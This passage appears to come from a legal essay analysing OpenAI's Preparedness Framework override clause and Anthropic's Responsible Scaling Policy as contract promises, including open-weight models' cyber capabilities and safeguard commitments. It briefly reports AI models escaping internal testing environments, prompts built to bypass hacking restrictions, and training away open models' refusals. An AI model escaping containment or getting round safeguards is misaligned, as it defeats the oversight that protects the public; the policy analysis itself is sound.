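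The hospital would still be entitled to a public acknowledgement, which has some value because the hospital would then know when to look for another supplier. Since the Seventh Circuit declined in *BRC* to ask how much a right was worth, this might be consideration. But the First Restatement's example of the agent suggests otherwise. The principal there was bound by the thirty days, not by the effort of writing a notice, so a developer that can make an announcement and drop its safeguards within the hour is hardly bound.

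That leaves the risk assessment, which the developer carries out itself. Under *Mattei v. Hopper*, a duty to judge in good faith can be consideration. A developer that must assess whether an adjustment would meaningfully increase the overall risk cannot drop its safeguards whenever they become expensive. If its engineers conclude that attackers would do much more damage with its model than with the rival's, it has to keep level 3, or at least go no lower than a level where the added risk is small.

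A developer that lowers its safeguards therefore probably still has obligations, even when the rival has no safeguards. The promise satisfies 77(a) mainly because the developer must assess the risk honestly. The duty to be more protective than the rival adds very little. A court that found 77(a) unsatisfied could still enforce the contract because of the developer's obligations before the rival's release.

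However, the hospital may be entitled only to the developer's honest judgment. The reasonableness standard suits judgments that outsiders can check, and an estimate of the chance of a disaster that has never happened is very hard to check. Two careful experts could look at the same evidence and disagree about whether removing a safeguard would lead to five more attacks or 50. Unless the developer's internal documents contradicted its published assessment, the hospital would have trouble proving a breach.

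### Rivals' models under section 4.2

OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using section 4.3. Under section 4.2, the Safety Advisory Group decides whether the safeguards on a proposed release sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm. The listed factors for this decision include the model's capability, the threats it poses, the strength of its safeguards and "the baseline risk from other deployments." The group reviews other companies' deployed models that have crossed the thresholds, along with any public evidence of their safeguards.

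OpenAI considers competitors' current models only when it decides which safeguards a High or Critical model needs. Before that, it decides whether a biology model is High by comparing the help the model gives a novice with the tools available in 2021. A model can therefore count as High even if every competitor already sells something equally dangerous.

At that later stage, sections 4.2 and 4.3 overlap, as the table shows.

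| | Section 4.2 | Section 4.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct by another company that counts | Deploying a model past a threshold, with or without good safeguards | Developing or releasing such a model without comparable safeguards |
| Evidence needed | A review that includes public evidence of the safeguards | Rigorous confirmation |
| What may change | The finding that safeguards suffice for a particular release | The level of safeguards OpenAI requires in the capability area |
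| Limit on risk | The safeguards must still "sufficiently minimize" the risk | No meaningful increase in overall risk |
| Specific duty to acknowledge the change publicly | No | Yes |
| Duty to be more protective than the rival | No | Yes |

Either of two sections could let OpenAI release a model without the safeguard that prevented 100 attacks a year before the rival's release and only five afterwards. Under section 4.3, OpenAI could remove the safeguard from its requirements after confirming the rival's release, announcing the change and making sure that it stayed ahead of the rival. Under section 4.2, the Safety Advisory Group could consider a new model without the safeguard, note that most attackers would use the rival's model anyway, and find that the remaining safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk. The model would have the same protection either way, but under section 4.2 the group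 would not have to meet the limits in section 4.3.

OpenAI could answer that section 4.3 changes the standard, while section 4.2 only applies the existing one. There is a good legal argument for this distinction, since courts generally avoid reading one term of a contract in a way that makes another pointless. If the group could always do under section 4.2 what section 4.3 permits only within limits, OpenAI would have had no reason to write those limits. On this reading, the group may use information about rivals to understand a threat, for example by learning which attacks have become common, but may not accept weaker safeguards just because a rival has none.

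Outsiders can't easily tell which of these the group has done. If OpenAI's standard were that a model may answer at most 20 of 1,000 dangerous requests, anyone could see that the group had changed it by approving a model that answered 200. But "sufficiently minimize" contains no number, so the group can accept much weaker safeguards and maintain, perhaps sincerely, that the standard is the same and only the circumstances are different.

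Section 4.2 places some limits on OpenAI's discretion. The group must be confident that the safeguards are sufficient, and in a contract it would have to make that judgment honestly. But its members are OpenAI leaders, not outsiders. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI also commits to publishing its reasoning for major deployments, which should reveal a rival's influence if it was important to the decision. However, OpenAI may redact or summarize that reasoning, including to protect intellectual property.

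A hospital that copied both sections into its contract would therefore lose much of what it gained from section 4.3. The developer would not have to wait for a rival to release an unprotected model, or stay ahead of a rival that did. The hospital could avoid this by defining the safeguards themselves, as the level 3 contract does, or by excluding rivals' deployments from the group's considerations.

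### Arguments over the clause

OpenAI's stated reason for section 4.3 is that a rival's unprotected system could "limit the degree to which we can reduce risk using our safeguards." This is plausible for safeguards against malicious users, which are also costly. OpenAI estimates that its newer monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of running the models it monitors. Safeguards also hinder people who use AI to defend computer systems. OpenAI tested Astra on building working demonstrations of security flaws, a common step in deciding which flaws to fix first. The model completed 2.4 percent of the tasks with its ordinary safeguards and 92 percent with the access OpenAI gives to approved defenders. If attackers already had an unprotected model of equal ability, keeping the ordinary safeguards on everyone else could leave defenders at a disadvantage.

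But the same figures weaken the case for reducing safeguards for everyone. OpenAI can help defenders by verifying their identities and giving them wider access, while keeping the safeguards for other users. An adjustment under section 4.3 would be most useful where OpenAI can't tell good users from bad ones, but a mistake in the risk assessment would also be most dangerous there.

Some criticism of the 2025 framework concerns its standards more generally. Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes about AI companies' safety practices, thought the new structure was more sensible than the old one and welcomed its attention to models that misbehave inside the company. But in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, he objected that the sections on safeguards generally don't state how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment."

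If he is right, the dispute over section 4.3 is partly about the wrong clause, because a developer needs an exception only when its rule would otherwise stop it. The limits on the exception are fairly demanding by the standards of commercial contracts, and a company that used the clause carelessly would be embarrassed by the requirement to confirm, announce and stay ahead. But these limits protect the public only to the extent that OpenAI has to use section 4.3 to weaken its safeguards.

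His objection goes somewhat too far if it means that the framework commits OpenAI to nothing. Releasing a High model with no safeguards against misuse would be hard to reconcile with any honest reading of "sufficiently minimize", at least while no rival had done the same. The commitment is weakest against partial cuts to safeguards, which are the cuts a company under commercial pressure is most likely to make.

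### No known use

There appears to be no public record of OpenAI invoking section 4.3. Any use should have left one, because OpenAI may not make an adjustment without acknowledging it publicly.

The release of Astra would have been an obvious occasion to invoke the clause, because work on the safeguards for a Critical model delayed it. OpenAI instead strengthened the safeguards. In tests using prompts designed to bypass its restrictions on hacking, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. On September 1, OpenAI announced that Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk of severe harm for release. It did not mention a rival's model or a lower requirement. Two days later, the OpenAI system card attributed the decision to a recommendation by the Safety Advisory Group and a determination by the company's leadership, which is the ordinary procedure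 under section 4.2.

That procedure allows the group to consider what other companies have deployed, and the public has only a summary of the internal report the group relied on. Rivals' models may or may not have influenced the decision. The lack of an announcement under section 4.3 doesn't settle this, because OpenAI has to make one only when it calls what it is doing an adjustment.

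## When the triggering event has already happened

An outside trigger protects the promisee only while the event is still uncertain. If a car's owner promises to sell it to you if it rains tomorrow, the promise limits her because it may rain. It wouldn't limit her if the condition were rain yesterday and she already knew the day had been dry, even though she can't control the weather in either case. An override clause triggered by a rival's release of an unprotected model has the same weakness if such a release has already happened when the parties sign. By late 2026, several companies had published powerful models for anyone to download, so a hospital signing now would have to check whether the trigger has already occurred.

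### A condition the promisor knows cannot occur

Under section 76(1), the owner's promise is not consideration if she knows, when she makes it, that the condition cannot occur. Suppose she knows this, but her buyer was abroad yesterday and, not knowing it, agrees to pay $20 for the promise. He can refuse to pay because she took no risk in return. The rule depends on the promisor's knowledge, so it protects a promisee who knows less than she does.

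The First Restatement left this case to section 78. In the text that Williams reprinted, that section covered a promisor who "knows or has reason to know" that she can perform without giving anything up. Under that wording, an owner could not escape the rule by keeping her curtains closed to avoid seeing that the event had happened.

The result is different if neither party knows that the event has happened. Williston discussed a sale of land for a lump sum, in which the parties agreed to adjust the price once a surveyor had measured the tract. The seller would refund money for each missing acre, and the buyer would pay more for each extra one. The tract turned out to be larger than they had thought, so the seller's promise of a refund had been empty from the start, but the court still made the buyer pay for the excess. In another case, after their relative died but before they knew what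 was in the will, heirs agreed to divide the estate evenly. The court enforced the agreement even though the heirs who were left the least had promised nothing of value.

Williston thought both decisions were right because the law looks at a bargain "not from the standpoint of universal intelligence but from the standpoint of the parties." To someone who hasn't read the will, the risk is as real as if the relative had not yet written it. His test was whether a reasonable person, on the facts known at the time of the bargain, would think the promisor might have to give something up.

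### When the known event frees the promisor

Section 76(1) deals with a duty that can never begin. In the hospital's contract, by contrast, the developer owes level 3 safeguards from the first day, and a rival's release ends that duty. The Restatement's rules still lead to a similar result if both sides know the release has already happened.

If the contract says that the duty ends once a rival has released an unprotected model, the developer never has a duty, and section 76(1) applies directly. If the contract says that the developer "may" then lower its safeguards, it owes level 3 until it decides otherwise, which it can do immediately. That is a choice of alternative performances under section 77, and one alternative, suspending everything, requires nothing of the developer. Section 77(b) would save the promise only if some event might remove that alternative before the developer chose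 it. If people have already downloaded the rival's model, this is very unlikely, because the rival can't recall the copies.

According to the treatise chapter *Mutual Promises*, a contingent promise is consideration as long as the promisor "is not free to refuse performance at pleasure." After a known release, the developer is free to refuse, so its promise is no better as consideration than one with an unconditioned override. Any other limits in the contract still restrict the developer. A notice period or a floor at level 2 would make the promise consideration, and the honest risk assessment that OpenAI's section 4.3 requires probably would too.

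A court might avoid the problem by reading the clause to cover only future releases. A hospital that pays $100,000 for level 3 when everyone knows about an unprotected model presumably thinks it is buying something. "If another developer releases" can refer to future releases only, and a court that wanted to give the contract some effect would probably read it that way. "If another developer has released" is harder to read that way. The parties could settle the matter by listing the models already on the market and agreeing that none of them triggers the clause.

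### Three signing dates

Suppose a rival releases a model on March 1 that is as capable as the developer's and has no serious safeguards, but nobody realizes how capable it is until a laboratory publishes test results on May 1. The hospital's contract runs for a year from signing, and the developer may lower its safeguards without limit if another developer "has released" such a model. Level 3 is worth $10,000 a month to the hospital.

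If the parties sign on January 1, the developer must provide level 3 for at least January and February, worth $20,000. It would have owed all twelve months if the rival had held back. The developer's promise is consideration, so the hospital owes the $100,000.

If they sign on April 1, the release has already happened but neither of them knows. By Williston's reasoning, the promise is still consideration because both saw a real chance that the developer would owe level 3 all year. But the release triggers the clause whether or not anyone knows about it, so the developer was never obligated to maintain level 3. In practice, it would maintain level 3 until it read the test results in May. The hospital would get about $10,000 worth of protection and still owe $100,000.

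If they sign on June 1, both know the triggering event has already happened. The developer can suspend everything immediately, so its promise is not consideration and the hospital owes nothing.

The hospital therefore does worst under the April contract, where it has to pay for protection that the developer may withdraw. The law of mistake might help it, because courts sometimes let a party out of a contract when both sides were wrong about a basic assumption, unless that party had accepted the risk. The heirs knew that they hadn't seen the will and made their bargain for that reason, whereas a hospital and a developer may have assumed that no such model existed. It would also help if the trigger required the developer to confirm the release first, because the developer would owe level 3 until it had done so.

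The answer changes again if the developer had privately tested the rival's model in March and said nothing, because it would have known in April that it could immediately withdraw everything it was promising. By the reasoning behind section 76(1), the hospital would not have to pay.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The releases most likely to count today are open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) so that anyone can run or modify the model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long before a given date a publicly available closed model first reached the same score as each leading open model on an index of general ability. On December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind. The gap depends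 on how recently someone has released an open model. Kimi was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4, and the lag has grown by a day each day since.

Open-weight models appear to lag further behind in hacking ability than they do in general. In May, the research group Epoch AI put the general lag at four months on its *Open-weight models* page. Its October report, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026), covers hacking ability. The best open-weight model on the report's cybersecurity index, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind the closed frontier. Moonshot had not yet released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found gaps of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones, so public scores may overstate open models' abilities.

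These lags affect the hospital's contract and OpenAI's clause differently. The hospital's trigger requires a model of "similar ability" to the one it uses. If that model is the best on the market when the parties sign, no open model matches it yet, but one probably will by the end of the year. OpenAI's trigger requires a rival to reach OpenAI's High or Critical threshold. These thresholds stay fixed while open models improve, so a six-month lag only means that open models cross a threshold about six months after closed ones do.

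### Whether a released model has reached High

In cybersecurity, a model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, for example by carrying out whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or by automating both the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. OpenAI has placed several of its models at this level, including GPT-5.6 Sol (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). The system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, also treated that model as High, but as a precaution, because OpenAI could not rule out that it had crossed the threshold.

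That precaution matters because of a comparison published in July by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI gave models 70 short hacking tasks and five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released in June, did about as well as GPT-5.3-Codex. So anyone could download a model roughly as good at these tasks as one that OpenAI had treated as High as a precaution.

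This is the best evidence that a qualifying release has happened, but it isn't conclusive, because matching a model that might be High doesn't establish that GLM-5.2 is High. AISI also ran a longer test, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, even though the network had no active defenders. However, AISI did little to get the best performance out of the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

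Z.ai released its next model, GLM-5.3, in August. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) gave it security fixes for the Firefox browser that were already public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. This is strong evidence that the model can exploit vulnerabilities, but weaker evidence that it can discover them, because a published fix shows an attacker where to look.

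Other leading open models have done less well. In July, shortly before Moonshot was due to release Kimi K3's weights, US and UK government testers published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent overall, against an average of 76.2 percent for top US models (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

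Its successor shows why general ability is a poor guide here. The programmer Simon Willison noted that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on a general index, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 53. Astra did well enough in hacking tests that OpenAI said in August it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. But Moonshot had removed cyber-related data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). It is unclear how well this worked, or how cheaply somebody could train the skills back in.

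The lack of comparable safeguards is easier to establish. A rival that keeps its model on its own servers may have monitoring that outsiders can't see, but the developer of an open-weight model can't monitor or ban people who run it on their own computers. Users can also often train away its refusals. AISI's testers met few refusals, and they got past those of another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, by trying again. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

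### OpenAI's comparison for gpt-oss

OpenAI has itself compared a model with rivals' models before deciding whether to release it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), by Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI, describes the preparations for publishing the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. The researchers assumed that attackers would modify the model, so they modified it themselves before release. For biology, they trained gpt-oss on tasks related to creating threats and let it browse the web. For hacking, they trained it on security competition problems.

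The modified gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model below the High threshold in both areas. The researchers also compared it with other companies' open-weight models and found that it might add slightly to the biological capabilities already available in open models, but would not substantially advance them. These results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

OpenAI did not use section 4.3 here. It had concluded that gpt-oss was below High, so it had no High safeguards to lower, and it did not find that any rival had crossed the threshold. But the comparison shows how rivals' releases can factor into a decision even when no triggering event has occurred.

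The 2025 results are out of date because the open models in that comparison came out before GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. If OpenAI repeated the exercise today, a much more capable model could count as not substantially advancing what is openly available. Moonshot's standard is looser still, because the company aims not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability," and that frontier includes closed models with safeguards. Moonshot could publish the weights of a model as dangerous as any of those and still meet its aim.

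### Which date the present resembles

For cybersecurity, December 2026 seems closer to the June contract than to the January one. The releases are public, their safeguards are plainly weak, and a developer that follows the field has read the test results, but there is no public finding that any of these models is High. A developer that signed now could say it didn't know the trigger had occurred, but it would have trouble saying it had no reason to know.

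There is less evidence in the other areas OpenAI tracks. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its cyber results. SaferAI placed GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading closed models on biology tasks as well as hacking, but that is one evaluation. None of these tests measured how much an open model speeds up AI research.

OpenAI could largely settle the question for cybersecurity by testing GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro as it tested gpt-oss. Because it can download their weights, it could train the models to stop refusing, train them on hacking tasks, and run the tests it uses for its own High threshold. Government institutes could do the same and publish the results. Once the results were public, neither party to a new contract could easily claim ignorance of them.

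A hospital doesn't have to wait for those tests. Before signing, it can ask the developer what tests the developer has run on rivals' models, and have the developer warrant in the contract that no qualifying release has occurred. If the warranty were false, the hospital would have a claim for breach even if the developer had believed it, so the developer would bear the risk that falls on the hospital in the April contract.

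## Anthropic's commitments that depend on what competitors do

A trigger that has already occurred is bad for the hospital only if it reduces what the developer owes. A clause can instead require more of the developer once its rivals have acted. Most of the competitor terms in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy now work this way, although earlier versions had an override clause much like OpenAI's.

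### The override clause in versions 1 and 2

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), from September 2023, let the company loosen its own restrictions in an "extreme emergency." The policy's example was a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, in a situation where AI could help to stop it. Williams and Freund repeat this example in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organization GovAI.

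Version 2, released in October 2024, had a much broader clause in a footnote. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was "on track to imminently pass", one of the policy's capability thresholds without equivalent protections. If it did, it would also invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate the risk. This trigger was easier to meet than the one OpenAI adopted six months later, because a rival only had to be on track to pass a threshold. OpenAI has to confirm that a rival has developed or released a dangerous system.

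The footnote mattered because it qualified a strict duty. Under version 2.2, the last one before the rewrite, Anthropic had to show that it had the safeguards that a model's abilities required. If it could not, it promised to "restrict model deployment and further scaling." It could use faster or simpler measures in the meantime, but only if they gave the same level of assurance. It also had to treat a model as having crossed a capability threshold unless the company could show otherwise.

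### The February 2026 rewrite

Version 3.0 took effect on February 24, 2026, and dropped the general duty to stop when safeguards fall short. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It still plans, for example, to keep at least its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. But it now recommends that the industry adopt security strong enough to stop a government from stealing a model, and says it "cannot commit to following" that recommendation alone.

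Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem, in which one developer's restraint does little good unless the others hold back too. If five developers each create an equal share of the risk and one stops, four-fifths of the risk remains, or more if its customers move to the other four. Anthropic argues that the developers with the weakest protections would then determine how fast development proceeds, and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research.

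The argument is stronger for some dangers than for others. A criminal refused by one company can go to another, but a company that halts a model likely to sabotage its operators removes that danger whatever its rivals do. A leader that pauses may also slow the companies following it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), accepts that "being ahead also accelerates the field."

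Anthropic also gave practical reasons. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but a long laboratory trial did not show that the risk was high. Governments had been slow to act. The policy's higher levels might have required security that RAND, a research institute, called "currently not possible." Williams and Freund also report the justification that a duty to pause gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that it had crossed a threshold.

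Comparisons with rivals can still help Anthropic justify going ahead. Under the current version, 3.4, Anthropic may find that the industry's models pose a high risk but argue that its own add relatively little. It must then explain in its regular Risk Report how its abilities and safeguards compare with its competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. These requirements don't limit how dangerous a model may be.

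### The three scenarios in Appendix A

Appendix A contains three commitments that depend on competitors. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the policy's threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic's models would meet this threshold if they could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic would also consider the threshold met if the pace of AI progress had doubled, or if it expected the pace to double, provided that automation was plausibly a substantial cause and the trend pointed to even faster progress. If a normal year brings a ninefold gain in effective computing power, a year at double the pace would bring an 81-fold gain, equal to two normal years of progress.

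| Scenario | Trigger | Evidence required | Duty | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | Anthropic has, or will imminently have, a highly capable model, and no competitor soon will | "Clear evidence" about competitors | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and deployment as needed | Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |
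| Competitors with strong safety measures | Every competitor that has, or soon will have, a highly capable model can make such an argument | "Strong evidence" | Match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction for its own highly capable models, and delay until it can | Nothing stated, though the delay ends once Anthropic catches up |
| A competitor's better safeguard | The safeguard significantly improves on Anthropic's, and Anthropic could match it at similar or lower cost | "Strong evidence" | Make a significant effort to match or exceed it, without necessarily delaying anything | Nothing stated |

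The policy recommends that a developer making the "strong argument" show that its model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe on its own. The developer should also show that neither outside attackers backed by powerful governments nor its own staff, including the chief executive, could use the model to cause one.

The scenarios leave out what may be the most likely case. Suppose Anthropic and two rivals will all have highly capable models by spring, and only one of the rivals can make a strong argument that its model is safe. Neither commitment to delay applies, because Anthropic isn't in the lead and its competitors don't all have strong safety measures. Anthropic would "strongly consider pausing", but that doesn't commit it to a pause. Under version 2, the other rival's carelessness would have allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards, but Anthropic would have had a duty to maintain them until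 it chose to lower them.

### Triggers that create a duty

OpenAI has a duty from the start to have certain safeguards, though a rival's bad conduct can release it. Anthropic has no duty to delay unless it has a clear lead or its rivals behave well, so Appendix A is structured like a promise to sell a car if it rains. Williams and Freund describe Anthropic's rewrite as a similar reversal, from a high level of protection that the company might lower to a lower level that it might raise.

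The starting point matters most when nobody knows what the rivals are doing. Suppose the hospital can choose between two contracts:

- The developer owes level 3, but it may drop to level 2 once it confirms that a rival lacks comparable safeguards.
- The developer owes level 2, but it must rise to level 3 once it has strong evidence that every rival has comparable safeguards.

If the developer knows everything about its rivals, the least careful rival determines the outcome under both contracts. If the rivals are so secretive that the developer can't tell how careful they are, the contract that starts at level 3 gives the hospital $120,000 worth of protection over the year, and the one that starts at level 2 gives it $72,000 worth. A strict standard of evidence makes OpenAI's clause harder to use, but it also makes Anthropic's duties less likely to arise.

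Anthropic's promise in Appendix A could still be consideration if a customer paid for it. Under section 76, the promise would fail as consideration only if Anthropic knew that none of the scenarios could occur. Anthropic partly controls whether the first scenario occurs, since it could avoid the duty by never building a highly capable model. But never building one would probably be consideration by itself, because Anthropic would be giving up an extremely valuable product, and a customer worried about such models would have a clear reason to pay for that. Similarly, the promisor in *Scott* could avoid chartering out a ship only by not buying one.

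### Clear evidence about competitors

Anthropic's duty to delay while in the lead depends on what it has evidence of, so it could be a year ahead and have no duty to delay if it lacked "clear evidence" that nobody else was close. The appendix doesn't define "clear" or "soon." Anthropic expects to often lack the information to determine whether a scenario applies, and in those cases it will use its "best judgment."

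Even evidence about Anthropic's own progress is hard to interpret. Anthropic gave METR extensive non-public data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), and METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the automation threshold by July 15. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just short of doubling. Yet most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking the models had not crossed the threshold. If experts with inside access disagree about Anthropic, Anthropic will rarely have clear evidence about companies whose internal data it can't see.

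Developers also have good reasons to hide this information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. If Anthropic's rivals are equally careful, they will withhold the evidence that could create Anthropic's duty to delay.

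If the commitment were part of a contract, Anthropic would probably have to look for evidence in good faith, as Omni had to seek a feasibility report, but it might search diligently and still find no clear evidence.

### A lead that delay uses up

The duty to delay is much easier to end than to create. It begins only with clear evidence about competitors, but it ends when Anthropic "no longer believe[s]" that it has a significant lead. The appendix doesn't require Anthropic to confirm anything or announce the change. By the reasoning in *Mattei*, the belief would have to be honest, so Anthropic could not end the delay merely because a launch had become more profitable. But a rumor about a rival's next model might be enough to make Anthropic honestly believe that it had lost its lead.

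Keeping the promise to delay also tends to end the duty to delay, because rivals catch up in the meantime. Suppose Anthropic is six months ahead and needs nine months to build a strong argument that its model is safe. After four months of delay, its closest rival is only two months behind, and Anthropic concludes that this lead is not significant. It may then release the model with less than half of the safety work done. The prevention doctrine would not help a customer here, because Anthropic would have lost its lead by keeping its promise.

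Anthropic may well intend this result, since it follows from the collective-action argument. The commitment requires the company to use its lead for safety work but not to fall behind, and four extra months of that work could help a lot. If the work takes longer than the lead lasts, the commitment allows Anthropic to release a highly capable model before showing it to be safe, though a reader could easily think the commitment rules that out.

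The commitment to match safe competitors has a different weakness. One careless competitor near the threshold prevents the duty from arising, even if several others have excellent safeguards. A careless newcomer would apparently end a duty that had already arisen, because the evidence would no longer cover every competitor.

### Significant effort without delay

The commitment to match a better safeguard is the most likely of the three to apply, because it covers all models and requires only one competitor to have done better. Suppose a rival's model answers 20 of 1,000 dangerous requests and Anthropic's answers 60, because the rival uses a cheap filter that it has described publicly. Anthropic would have to make a significant effort to get down to 20. It could release its next model with the weaker filter in the meantime, and it would not be in breach if that effort failed.

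This promise isn't illusory, because doing nothing would break it. A company that assigned no engineers to the problem would plainly fall short, though it is hard to say whether two engineers for a month would be enough. The cost test also favors Anthropic, because the duty doesn't arise if the filter would cost Anthropic much more than it cost the rival, even if Anthropic could easily afford it. Williams and Freund still consider the commitment a valuable addition that other companies should copy, because it encourages developers to compete on safety.

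### Whether any scenario has occurred

Anthropic does not appear to have announced that any of the three scenarios applies, but part of the trigger for the first may now be met. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), as quoted by Zinner, put the acceleration of progress at "less than a factor of 2." On November 9, Anthropic wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the automation threshold, although it called this assessment uncertain. The next day, in a filing for its stock market listing, it wrote that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

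The appendix refers to a highly capable model, while the November determination was about the company's pace. If Anthropic expects the models behind that pace soon, it probably "will imminently develop" a highly capable one. But the filing doesn't identify those models or say when Anthropic expects them.

Clear evidence that no competitor is close seems much less likely. Even the best open-weight model trails the best closed models by only a few months in general ability, and Anthropic's closed rivals are presumably closer. General ability is an imperfect guide to which developers can automate research, but that uncertainty also makes clear evidence harder to get.

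There is also little sign that all competitors have strong safety measures. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and others escaped internal testing environments over the summer. After those escapes, Anthropic would struggle to find strong evidence that every competitor near the threshold could contain a catastrophic risk.

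Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported in November that Anthropic had activated part of its policy, without naming the part. It may not have been Appendix A, because Anthropic also plans measures at the automation threshold that don't depend on competitors, such as keeping comprehensive logs of its critical AI development work and using AI to check them for threats.

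On November 30, Anthropic announced it was delaying its latest model. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company wanted its safety measures to keep up with development. According to CyberScoop, the delay gives researchers six more weeks to strengthen the model's safeguards, and Anthropic may extend it in January. The company has also limited its employees' use of the model.

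A commitment under Appendix A could require similar steps, but Anthropic doesn't seem to have taken them for that reason. CyberScoop doesn't connect the delay with the appendix, and Amodei describes the company's recent actions as voluntary and unilateral. The difference would matter if Anthropic wanted to resume early, because it can end a voluntary delay whenever it likes, but under the first scenario it would need a strong safety argument or a belief that it had lost its lead.

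### Whether the rewrite broke a promise

Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, included the rewrite in a list of criticisms of Anthropic in October 2026. He objected that version 3 "abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop" when the company can't give enough assurance about risk (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, 2026). According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei answered that the changes were necessary for flexibility. Williams and Freund report that other people lost trust in Anthropic because it had given the impression that its commitment to pause was binding and had failed to correct that impression.

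One defense is that the commitment was never absolute. Williams and Freund point out that the override clause in the footnote made all of the old commitments "conditional in principle," which is partly why losing the pause commitment worries them less than others. But a conditional duty still binds until the condition occurs, and Anthropic did not claim when it announced the rewrite that a rival had met the footnote's trigger. Version 3.0 described the dangerous situation, in which one developer pauses while others continue without strong protections, as having "not yet arisen." Anthropic loosened the policy by amending it, not by using the override clause. If the footnote had been its only way out, it would apparently have had to wait for a rival to act.

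Anthropic can also argue that it changed the policy before the abandoned duties fell due, and that it kept its existing safeguards. But anyone relying on the old policy lost one of its duties just as that duty was becoming likely to matter. On February 10, Anthropic determined that its Claude Opus 4.6 model did not cross the old policy's threshold for automating entry-level research, but acknowledged that crossing it was becoming hard to rule out with confidence. Crossing the threshold would have required the company to explain how it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing harmful goals. Two weeks later, version 3.0 dropped both the threshold and the duty to explain. Anthropic had by then voluntarily published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, so it was not hiding the issue.

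The most persuasive defense of the rewrite is that it made honesty easier. Williams and Freund disliked it at first, but concluded that openly dropping the commitment was better than keeping it and then using the override clause, because using the clause would have tempted Anthropic to understate how much risk it was adding. They also think Anthropic could have made more unconditional commitments without giving up much, such as requiring board approval before deploying models above a certain level of ability.

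Critics doubt that Anthropic will slow down without its rivals. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, took the company's prospectus to mean that it would let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals did, but would pace its development only if the whole industry did. The November delay shows that Anthropic will sometimes accept a costly pause alone, but it doesn't restore the old commitment, under which a pause didn't depend on management still wanting one.

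Since Anthropic had made no bargain with its readers, the rewrite was not a breach of contract. It probably didn't break a promise in the ordinary sense either, because Anthropic had always presented the policy as something it would revise. The critics have a stronger case when they complain that readers overestimated the old commitment. The footnote about rivals had little to do with that, because Anthropic could rewrite the whole policy whatever they did.

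## General powers to amend or decide alongside a specific trigger

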